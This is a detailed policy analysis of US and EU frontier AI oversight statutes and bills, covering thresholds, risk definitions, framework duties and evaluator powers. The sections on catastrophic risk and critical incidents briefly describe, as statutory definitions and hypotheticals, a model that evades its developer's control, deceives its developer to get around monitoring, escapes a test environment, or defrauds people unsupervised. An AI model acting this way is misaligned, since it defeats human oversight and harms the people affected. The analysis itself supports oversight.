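# What the law must say for governments to oversee frontier AI: prohibitions, evaluators' judgement and consequences

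## What an oversight law has to settle

Frontier AI oversight is the supervision of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, by governments or by private bodies that governments license. Lawmakers usually define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained or begun to train one. The harms at issue are large. US texts define a catastrophic risk roughly as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident involving a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union and several US states have enacted statutes on frontier AI oversight since 2024. Congress has not, though its members have written many bills.

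An oversight law has to settle what anyone may do when a developer and an outside evaluator, both knowledgeable and sincere, disagree about how dangerous a model is. Suppose a developer has finished training a model and has not released it, though its own engineers already use it in their work. An outside evaluator tests the model for three weeks and concludes that it would give a competent amateur real help in making a dangerous pathogen, and that the safeguards are too easy to get past. The developer's staff think that the test was unrealistic, that most of the same help is on the internet, and that a filter due next month will deal with the rest.

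Without a statute, an evaluator that objects to a model's release can do little more than argue its case and, if its contract allows, publish its findings. The developer can still release the model the next morning. Governments do sometimes act without a purpose-built law. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, as the Singapore broadcaster CNA noted in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But Congress had passed no AI statute setting out when such a suspension is justified or how it ends.

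The first dispute under a statute will probably be over whether it applies at all. The law has to define who is covered precisely enough that a company's lawyers cannot argue that a model only its own staff use doesn't count. Even when the law applies, a model's danger is not by itself a breach, so the law also needs to impose a prohibition or a duty on the developer, with a test for whether the developer has complied. The two sides in the example may agree on nearly every fact about the model and differ only on how much help to an amateur is too much, and whether to measure that help against a library, a search engine or last year's models. If the law only forbids "unsafe" models, whoever applies it will have to settle that whole dispute.

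The law must also settle who may apply the test, who pays for the work, and what the developer must let the evaluator see. The evaluator's conclusion becomes a finding once the law specifies its form and who receives it; if only the developer receives it, it is just advice. To stop the model, an official needs the power to issue an order. A penalty punishes a breach that has already happened, and it can't replace an order because a company with billions in revenue may choose to pay the fine and release on schedule. Finally, the evaluator or the official may be wrong, so the developer needs some route to review by a court or another independent body.

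The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, has all eight parts. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Going by the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would handle the case as follows. If the developer's revenue and spending put it in the top tier, it must retain a licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO judges whether the safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it determines that a catastrophic risk is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who may suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A developer that defies the order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day, but it can ask for an expedited hearing and go to federal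 court in Washington. If the IVO thinks the safeguards are inadequate but doesn't think a catastrophic risk is imminent, it reports the deficiency and recommends corrections, and the model can be suspended only if the Secretary separately finds an imminent risk.

### Rules and standards

Whoever drafts the duty and the test has to decide how much to fix in advance. A rule is a legal command whose content the drafter settles beforehand, while a standard leaves its content to be settled later by whoever applies it. "Do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, which an officer can apply with a speed gun and a driver can obey by glancing at the dashboard. "Do not drive faster than is reasonable" is a standard, and a judge has to hear about the rain, the parked cars and the school gates before applying it. The rule is sometimes wrong, because it catches a driver doing 55 on an empty road at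 dawn and lets through one doing 48 in fog. A good judge would get both cases right under the standard, but each would need a hearing, and the driver in the fog would have had to guess what speed was reasonable.

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, compared the costs of rules and standards in a 1992 article in the Duke Law Journal, *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules cost more to write, because somebody must study the conduct and work out the right answer before any case arises. Standards cost more to apply, because people subject to them must predict what an official or a court will decide, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and the official or court must then work out the answer afresh in each case. Kaplow therefore argued that rules are the better choice where the same conduct recurs often. Where the conduct is rare or each instance is different, most of the study that goes into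 a rule is wasted.

The comparison fits in one line. Let *W* be the extra cost of writing the rule, *a* the extra cost of each application under the standard, and *n* the number of applications before the rule goes out of date. The rule is cheaper when

*n* × *a* > *W*.

Suppose *W* is $4 million and *a* is $100,000, so the rule breaks even at 40 applications. A speed limit is applied that many times in a morning. But if an evaluator assesses each of five frontier developers twice a year, the rule is applied ten times a year and takes four years to break even. If a new training method makes its tests obsolete after two years, the government will have spent $4 million to save $2 million.

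Both features of the example are realistic. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, described its targets as a "handful of companies" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. As for change, Anthropic published its policy proposals, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), with the admission that evaluating frontier AI is a young discipline and that it is surer of some proposals than others. On cost alone, the central question of whether a given model is safe enough belongs under a standard, at least for now.

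The law can still use fixed rules for events that recur in much the same form at every company, such as filing a registration or reporting an incident. Lawmakers can set deadlines for these without understanding neural networks. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Even this rule contains a small standard, because the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that the incident has occurred. The weighing of benefits against catastrophic risk, by contrast, is entirely a standard. Senators considered another standard in September, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under this "duty of care", the commerce secretary could request proof that developers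 were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

One way to make outdated rules easier to replace is to have an agency write them instead of the legislature. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, with a review at least once a year. A yearly review may still be slow for this industry.

Another approach is to let developers write the rules. A safety framework is a developer's own account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and once a statute obliges the company to follow it, the framework works rather like a private rulebook. The people who know most about the model write the rules, and an auditor can check compliance fairly cheaply. But a company that drafts its own obligations can make them easy to meet. In a letter to Senate leaders of 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for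 Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other organisations insisted that government, not the companies, must set binding safety requirements (ARI, 2026). This objection is strong against any law that checks only whether a developer keeps its own promises, but weaker where somebody independent also judges whether the promises are good enough.

Timing also complicates the cost argument. Courts usually apply a standard of reasonable care after an accident, and the prospect of paying damages is supposed to keep people careful. When a harm kills thousands or bankrupts the company that caused it, a later judgement comes too late to do much good. Somebody has to apply the standard before release or internal use, while the evidence is still thin and the developer is still confident. So a standard for frontier AI needs an evaluator, unlike the reasonable-speed standard, and each application costs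 more than a hearing because it may delay a product.

The other is that officials know the companies they judge. An officer with a speed gun doesn't usually know the driver, but an official who applies a standard to one of five companies knows which company it is, and perhaps what its chief executive recently said about the president. According to CNA, the Trump administration had barred Anthropic from the Pentagon four months before the June suspension. Whatever the merits of either decision, wide discretion over so few companies makes favouritism and reprisal easier, and harder to prove. This is a reason to prefer rules in places where cost alone would favour a standard, and to take the review stage seriously everywhere else.

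### The main texts and their legal status

Four of the most important texts are enacted law. One of them, the European Union's AI Act, binds companies that offer general-purpose models on the EU market, with heavier duties for the most capable models. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in effect since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. New York has also enacted the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 adds yearly audits, starting in 2028, in which an independent auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework.

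These statutes resemble one another more than their separate origins would suggest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus around writing and publishing safety frameworks, shared by the state laws and approaches abroad. This may be the easiest part to agree on, because legislators can require publication without first agreeing on how safe is safe enough.

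The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a pending bill that Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which already contained a preemption clause that would displace state laws on AI model development for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum explained in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. House leaders sent H.R. 9925 to two committees the same day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

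No member of Congress has introduced Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act. The company confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft among lawmakers, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), described it as an early, private draft that turns the company's June framework into legislative language. The government could halt a model under the draft only by persuading a federal judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would itself be subject to the law it has drafted, but the draft is a rare written record of how much compulsion a frontier developer is prepared to accept.

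### Congress in December 2026

Neither federal text is close to passage. Senators from both parties negotiated a safety bill in September, but the talks had stalled by the end of the month, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The November elections then changed who will be negotiating. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Hakeem Jeffries is set to become Speaker in January, and Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

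The 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, and every bill that has not passed both chambers and reached the president by then lapses. Sponsors who still want a lapsed bill must reintroduce it under a new number, and they can change its contents. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations of the same kind. It remains the only complete version, because by the end of November Trahan had not released the full revised text. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by then, and Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

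That would cost her the bill's leading Republican, and the Democrats will still need Republican votes despite their new majorities. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry and has bristled at anything that might slow it down, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026). A federal oversight law in 2027 therefore needs either his signature or the many Republican votes required to override a veto.

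Both are possible. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said he hoped the parties would find common ground on "addressing catastrophic risk". A new House caucus on AI safety has chairs from both parties. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier, partly because aggressive state lawmaking puts pressure on Congress.

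It is much less clear what the members would be agreeing to. Proposals range from incident reporting and independent evaluation to a "kill switch" requirement and, from Senator Bernie Sanders, a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. AP found no consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final bill or on whether federal law should displace state law, known as preemption. Preemption may be harder to settle, because it is what much of the industry most wants from a federal statute, and Trahan's revision offers less of it than the July bill did. The states do not have to wait for Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and New York's statute takes effect on 1 January, before the new Congress has considered any bills.

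## Which developers, models and risks the rules cover

All the US texts, enacted and proposed, first apply a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. These operations are the additions and multiplications used to adjust a model's billions of numbers during training. If one chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, a cluster of 10,000 chips needs about 116 days to reach the US threshold and less than 12 days to reach 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The US texts then add a financial test, so that the heavier duties fall on companies that can afford them.

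| Text | Status | Compute test | Money test for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enacted, duties in force | Presumption above 10^25 operations; the Commission can designate other models | None |
| California SB 53 | Enacted, in force | More than 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, in effect from 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 | Same as California |
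| FRONTIER Act | Pending bill | More than 10^26 | Large: revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

California's figures come from the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's online archive as *California SB 53* (2025). Illinois adopted the same figures, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature first wanted to cover only models that exceeded both the 10^26 threshold and $100 million in compute costs (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and later signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier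 AI Developers*, 2026).

In California, every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model and report critical incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would add registration and a yearly compliance audit for large developers, and an IVO for very large ones. All the US texts cover a company once it starts a big enough training run, even if it never releases the model. The EU's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so they mostly exclude purely internal models.

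The US count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so splitting the training into stages doesn't help a developer stay under the threshold. It excludes the computing that a finished model uses to answer questions, although models often do better when they work on a question for longer. The definitions also don't mention the computing behind a larger model whose outputs a developer uses to train a smaller one.

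The money tests have gaps too. A start-up that begins selling in January 2027 and takes in $3 billion that year would not be a large developer in California until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act would shorten this delay by recalculating on the first day of every month. But it would not count a laboratory with $20 billion of investors' money and nothing to sell as a large developer, because a developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests. The spending test seems to have been written for such a laboratory, yet the laboratory could spend the whole $20 billion on training and never be required to produce a safety framework. As long as it released nothing, it would have to file only incident reports, not a model report. Making the spending test sufficient by itself would close this gap.

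The EU applies its threshold more loosely. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can still argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. The EU therefore combines a fixed rule with a standard that requires judgement. This should produce fewer mistakes than a threshold alone, but a company near the threshold can't be sure from its compute total whether its model is covered.

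### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Coverage only gets a developer into the system. The FRONTIER Act's strongest powers depend on a catastrophic risk, and the definition in the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives is narrow. Besides harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, it requires that the developer's work on the model, or its use or release of it, contribute materially to the harm, and that the model do at least one of three things:

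- it gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Three exclusions also apply: information that anyone can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model), lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving both the model and other software if the model did not contribute materially.

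Suppose a model running unsupervised defrauds 200,000 pensioners of $6,000 each. This is theft totalling $1.2 billion, but the bill doesn't define "incident", so it's unclear whether it counts as one incident or 200,000. A court might well accept that one campaign, run from one set of instructions, is a single incident. That argument would be much harder to make if hundreds of copies of the model, working for different criminals, each stole a share of the $1.2 billion.

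A medical model that recommends slightly wrong doses and kills 500 patients over a year is outside the definition, both because the patients die one at a time and because bad advice isn't among the listed behaviours. A single disaster can also fall outside when the model's behaviour isn't listed. If a model misreads a sensor while its operators are watching, and the resulting explosion kills 80 people, nobody has built a weapon, the model had human oversight, and it didn't escape anyone's control. The FRONTIER Act's definition of property includes intangible property but not the value of shares, so a model that set off a $300 billion fall in the stock market would add nothing to the total. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and SB 53 contain the same exclusion.

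SB 53 also resembles the federal bill in most other respects, but its weapons clause covers "expert-level assistance" and leaves out cyber weapons, a difference that could decide real cases. Suppose a gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a payment network that costs banks $3 billion. California's cyberattack clause wouldn't apply, because people were in charge throughout. The FRONTIER Act could cover the attack as help with a cyber weapon.

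But the federal wording creates another problem. In the dispute over the pathogen model in the previous section, the developer said that most of the help was already on the internet. The exclusion for public information lets a developer compare its model with a library or a search engine but not with other foundation models. The weapons clause doesn't rule out that second comparison. If a rival's public chatbot already gives the same help, the developer can argue that the help is "publicly available" and that the clause doesn't apply. On that reading, once one company released a dangerous capability, the clause would no longer cover other developers who released it later. Adding the exclusion's words about foundation models to the weapons clause would prevent this.

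The EU's concept of systemic risk is much wider. It covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so it could cover the pensioners and perhaps the patients, along with harms such as large-scale election manipulation that the US definitions don't mention. The drawback is that careful lawyers can disagree about almost any case. A narrow definition seems right for a power to shut a model down, since an official who could suspend models over harm to "society as a whole" could suspend nearly any model. A narrow definition is less suitable for duties that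 only require a company to look for risks and write them down.

### Incidents that need no catastrophe

The US texts use a separate term, critical safety incident, for events that a developer must report. Unlike a catastrophic risk, a critical safety incident has already happened, though it may not have hurt anyone.

The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of incident: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or the alteration or theft of those weights (the numbers that training produces, which are in effect the model itself); actual harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of the model; and the model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

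California's list looks almost identical, but theft of the weights and loss of control count there only if they lead to death or bodily injury. New York has the same condition, and so does the version of Illinois' bill in the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. If a thief copied a model's weights on a Friday and had done nothing with them by Monday, the FRONTIER Act would still require the developer to report the theft within days. California would not require a report until somebody was hurt, and by then the copies could have spread widely.

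The harmless cases are the ones officials could learn from in time, so the federal version is better, even if it produces more reports. But it leaves "loss of control" undefined. A model that escapes a sealed test environment for ten minutes arguably counts, and a developer that runs thousands of tests a week will want to know whether it has to report each escape.

### How a number drifts from its purpose

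Training compute serves as a proxy for dangerous capability, which is much harder to measure, especially before a model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports using compute because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. The paper also acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy and recommends it as an initial filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends a similar two-stage approach, in which compute determines which models are evaluated and the evaluations establish whether they are dangerous.

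A proxy that fits when a law passes may not fit five years later. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for legal rules that rely unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics. Such a rule can be overinclusive, covering things its purpose doesn't require, or underinclusive, missing things its purpose does require. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was underinclusive. Expecting digital tape to take over, Congress put royalties on digital recording devices, but its definition of digital musical recordings left out computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, which copied its music from hard drives, the court found that the Act didn't cover the device.

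The article's closest parallel to AI is the export control of supercomputers. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. It raised the limit three more times in 2000, finally to 85,000 million, 436 times the original figure. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a limit on single machines could do little good. The government still kept the measure until 2006.

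A fixed computing threshold for AI models becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford training runs of 10^26 operations, including companies whose models are unremarkable by then. Better training methods also let developers reach a given capability with less computing, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. New York's abandoned cost test would have made this second problem worse, because larger training runs would have fallen below it as chip prices fell.

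Some critics conclude that the law should not rely on compute at all. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* doubts that the measure will stay useful. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* points out that bias, disinformation and many other harms come from models far below the thresholds, and warns that a compute threshold may push companies towards methods that are more efficient but less transparent. The point about bias is true but is a weak objection to a law on catastrophic risk, since other laws can deal with biased hiring software. The point about incentives is harder to dismiss, because a developer that finds a way to train the same model with half the compute saves money and may also fall outside the law.

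No critic of compute thresholds has offered an alternative that a company can calculate before it starts training. The more practical response is to keep the threshold and make it easy to correct, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also advises.

### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary of Commerce to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

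How much this matters depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the cost of training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of 200. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of 4, since the article says compute per dollar doubles roughly every two years. The remaining factor of 50 is a rough measure of how much the compute needed fell, and implies that it halved about every eight and a half months.

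Let *C* be the compute that a developer uses for a certain capability today, *T* the threshold and *h* the halving time. A later developer can reach the same capability below the threshold after

*t* = *h* × log₂(*C*/*T*).

For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, *C*/*T* is 4 and the wait is two halvings, or 17 months. The halving time was estimated from small image classifiers several years ago, and frontier models may well improve more slowly. If it is twice as long, the wait is 34 months. Either way, within three years the bill could fail to cover a new model as capable as one it covered at the start, and the officials reviewing the thresholds could only leave them unchanged or raise them.

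The clause also conflicts with its own criteria. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level best suited to covering the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excluding the rest, taking account of advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are mostly a reason to lower the compute figure, so the Under Secretary could apply the criteria and arrive at a number that the bill doesn't allow.

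The restriction has some merit. It stops an agency from extending its authority to hundreds of start-ups without a vote in Congress, and it makes sense for the revenue and spending tests because inflation and growth will pull more companies over those thresholds. The history of supercomputer controls is weaker support, even though every correction there was upwards. There was little point in stopping American companies from selling fast computers once foreign manufacturers sold equally fast ones, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become less dangerous when more companies can afford to train one.

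A threshold that only rose would work well for a law meant simply to follow the leading developers. California's SB 53 leans towards that purpose. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that "frontier model" keeps referring to models at the frontier. The legislature also found that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may then be needed. The department can recommend raising or lowering the threshold, but only the legislature can act on its recommendations. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold in either direction without a new statute.

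Because the FRONTIER Act's stated criterion is catastrophic risk, setting the compute threshold too high is a worse mistake than setting it too low. A threshold that is too high leaves a dangerous model subject to no duties, while one that is too low makes some harmless companies publish a report with each model. If the Under Secretary could lower the threshold, with the 180 days' notice the bill already requires for raising it, small developers would face little extra burden, because the revenue and spending tests would still exempt them from audits and IVOs.

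## What developers are forbidden to do

The company with the pathogen model is big enough for all of these laws and bills to cover it, and it wants to release the model tomorrow. No US state forbids the release simply because the model is dangerous. California forbids the company to break its own safety framework or to mislead people about catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois will impose similar duties from January 2027. The federal proposals and the EU's AI Act contain other rules, some of which would apply to the release itself.

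### Breaking one's own framework

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same words. The wording matches because the framework duties in the June draft behind the bill "closely track the state laws", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. "Comply with" matters most because it turns a company policy into a legal obligation.

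To prove a breach, an attorney general needs the framework and evidence of what the company did, and nobody has to decide how dangerous the model is. Suppose a company promises in its framework to hold back any model that an outside tester considers a real help to amateurs making pathogens, until a filter blocks that help. If the tester has reached that conclusion and the filter is a month away, releasing the model tomorrow is a breach, regardless of how much of the same help is on the internet. But if the company only promises to "consider external findings alongside other relevant evidence", it can consider the findings briefly and release the model the same day without breaching its framework.

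The company can nearly always tell in advance whether it complies. Outsiders can read the framework, apart from any redactions, but they can't easily see what the company does, which audits help with. Of the three states with frontier laws, only Illinois requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia has only told its officials to study whether a system of IVOs would work. The FRONTIER Act's auditor would report whether a large developer had "substantially complied" with its framework and describe any material deviations.

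The simplest way to evade the duty is to promise very little. Vague promises are hard to break, so lawyers will tend to advise them. To counter this, the FRONTIER Act lists nine subjects that every framework must cover, including the developer's risk thresholds and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. But section 4 requires only "information relating to how" the developer does these things, so a developer could meet this requirement by disclosing an absurdly high threshold.

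A company can also change a promise that has become inconvenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days afterwards to publish a justification, and California allows the same time. So the company could delete the promise about outside testers, release the model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later. Legislators could prevent this by delaying any change that weakens a framework until the justification has been public for 30 days. Changes that strengthen it could still apply immediately.

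### False statements and registration

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It forbids large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks as well. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar excuse but a much narrower prohibition. A developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" the subjects of the report it publishes with each new model. If the chief executive falsely told a newspaper that outside testers had found nothing worrying in the pathogen model, California's prohibition would apply. The federal one would not, because it covers only the model report, which also leaves out the safety framework. Another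 clause covers material misstatements in the reports that very large developers file after an IVO's assessment, and existing federal criminal law already punishes deliberate lies to the government. The gap therefore mostly concerns public statements, where investors, customers and journalists get their information.

A false-statement case under the federal wording depends on what the company knew, so the evidence will usually be internal messages and test results. An honest company can comply with little trouble, but a less honest one can say less or switch to opinion, because "we believe the risk is low" is much harder to disprove than "the testers found nothing". The model report limits this tactic by requiring the developer to publish its risk assessments and their results.

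Registration is the closest thing in the bill to a clear-cut rule. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model, in whole or in part" unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid the fee. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every year, or sooner if the details or the ownership of a model change. The Under Secretary publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so anyone can check whether a company is on it. The one obvious way around the duty is to keep an ownership stake below the disclosure threshold. A private company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, so an investor can stay hidden by holding 4.9%, and a publicly traded company must name only owners of at least 50%.

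Section 4 gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a complete and accurate filing, so registration is not a licence, even though the phrase "may not develop" makes it sound like one. The company with the pathogen model could register immediately. Registration gives the government a contact in an emergency but does nothing else for safety.

### Releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 contained a more direct prohibition. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as biological weapons. California's legislature had passed a similar clause in SB 1047 the year before, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

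Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature's leaders had agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with duties based on California's law and removed the unreasonable-risk clause. New York's law will therefore punish a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for releasing an unreasonably dangerous model if that framework allows it.

The lost clause would have applied to the pathogen dispute regardless of what the company had promised. The state could have acted before anyone died, but it would have had to prove a risk and persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable. The evaluator and the company's staff disagree about that, so the company couldn't have known in advance how a court would rule. It would have had to either guess or wait for the filter.

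Hochul's complaint that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" is partly justified here. Drivers and doctors are also held to standards of reasonableness, but courts have applied those standards in many thousands of cases. With only a handful of AI developers, there might be one case in five years, and it would concern a product worth billions. A developer would gain little from clever drafting, though, because a court can look past the wording of its framework to the risk itself. It could more easily avoid liability by running few tests, which would create little evidence against it. A ban on unreasonable risk therefore needs a duty to test alongside it.

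Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 as a state senator, enters Congress in January. He has proposed independently verified safety standards with fines for violations, according to Crowell & Moring. That could restore the substance of the lost clause, with more of its content fixed in advance.

### Releasing a model before an official review

Another way to avoid arguing over "unreasonable" in court is to make developers submit to a review before deployment. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill before the U.S. Senate from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for this purpose. Nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without taking part in the programme and handing over whatever the Secretary of Energy requests and needs for it, which may include the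 system's code, training data and weights.

The bill does not require a model to pass any test before release. The department would test the model, including with testers as skilled as real attackers, and give the company a formal report on the risks. Even if the department concluded that the pathogen model was the most dangerous it had ever tested, the company could release it the same day. The programme is meant to gather evidence for Congress. The Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly with certification and licensing, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

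It is easy to prove whether a company has handed over its files, but harder to establish when it has taken part in the programme, because the bill doesn't specify whether a developer complies once it submits a model or only once the tests are finished. On the stricter reading, officials who disliked a model could in effect veto it, without having to meet any criteria, by testing it further or asking for more material indefinitely. Developers could more easily evade the ban on deploying untested models, because the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to people outside the company. A developer can therefore use an untested model internally for as long as it likes, though it must still take part in the programme. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on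 AI legislation of theirs.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation also provides for an evaluation before release. The evaluator could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A developer would therefore have to prove at most that it submitted the model and waited. This appeals to a company planning a launch because it can know the requirement in advance.

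The deadline matters a good deal if the evaluator is understaffed. Suppose it can review 12 models a year and developers submit 20. With OpenAI's deadline, eight models a year are released without a finished review, and the public bears the risk. Without any deadline, the queue grows by eight models a year. By the end of the third year, 24 models are waiting, which is two years' work for the evaluator, and the delay falls on developers who may have done nothing wrong. A deadline also tempts developers to hand over their material slowly, unless the clock starts only when the evaluator has everything it asked for. A reasonable compromise might be a deadline that the evaluator can extend once, for stated reasons, when early results look bad.

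Other federal texts avoid prior review. *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explained that the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act relied on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto over release. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer publish its model report when it releases the model. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Crowell & Moring describe as directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards for organisations that use AI agents. On that description, the bill would affect how a bank, for example, runs an agent, but would not delay the release of the underlying model.

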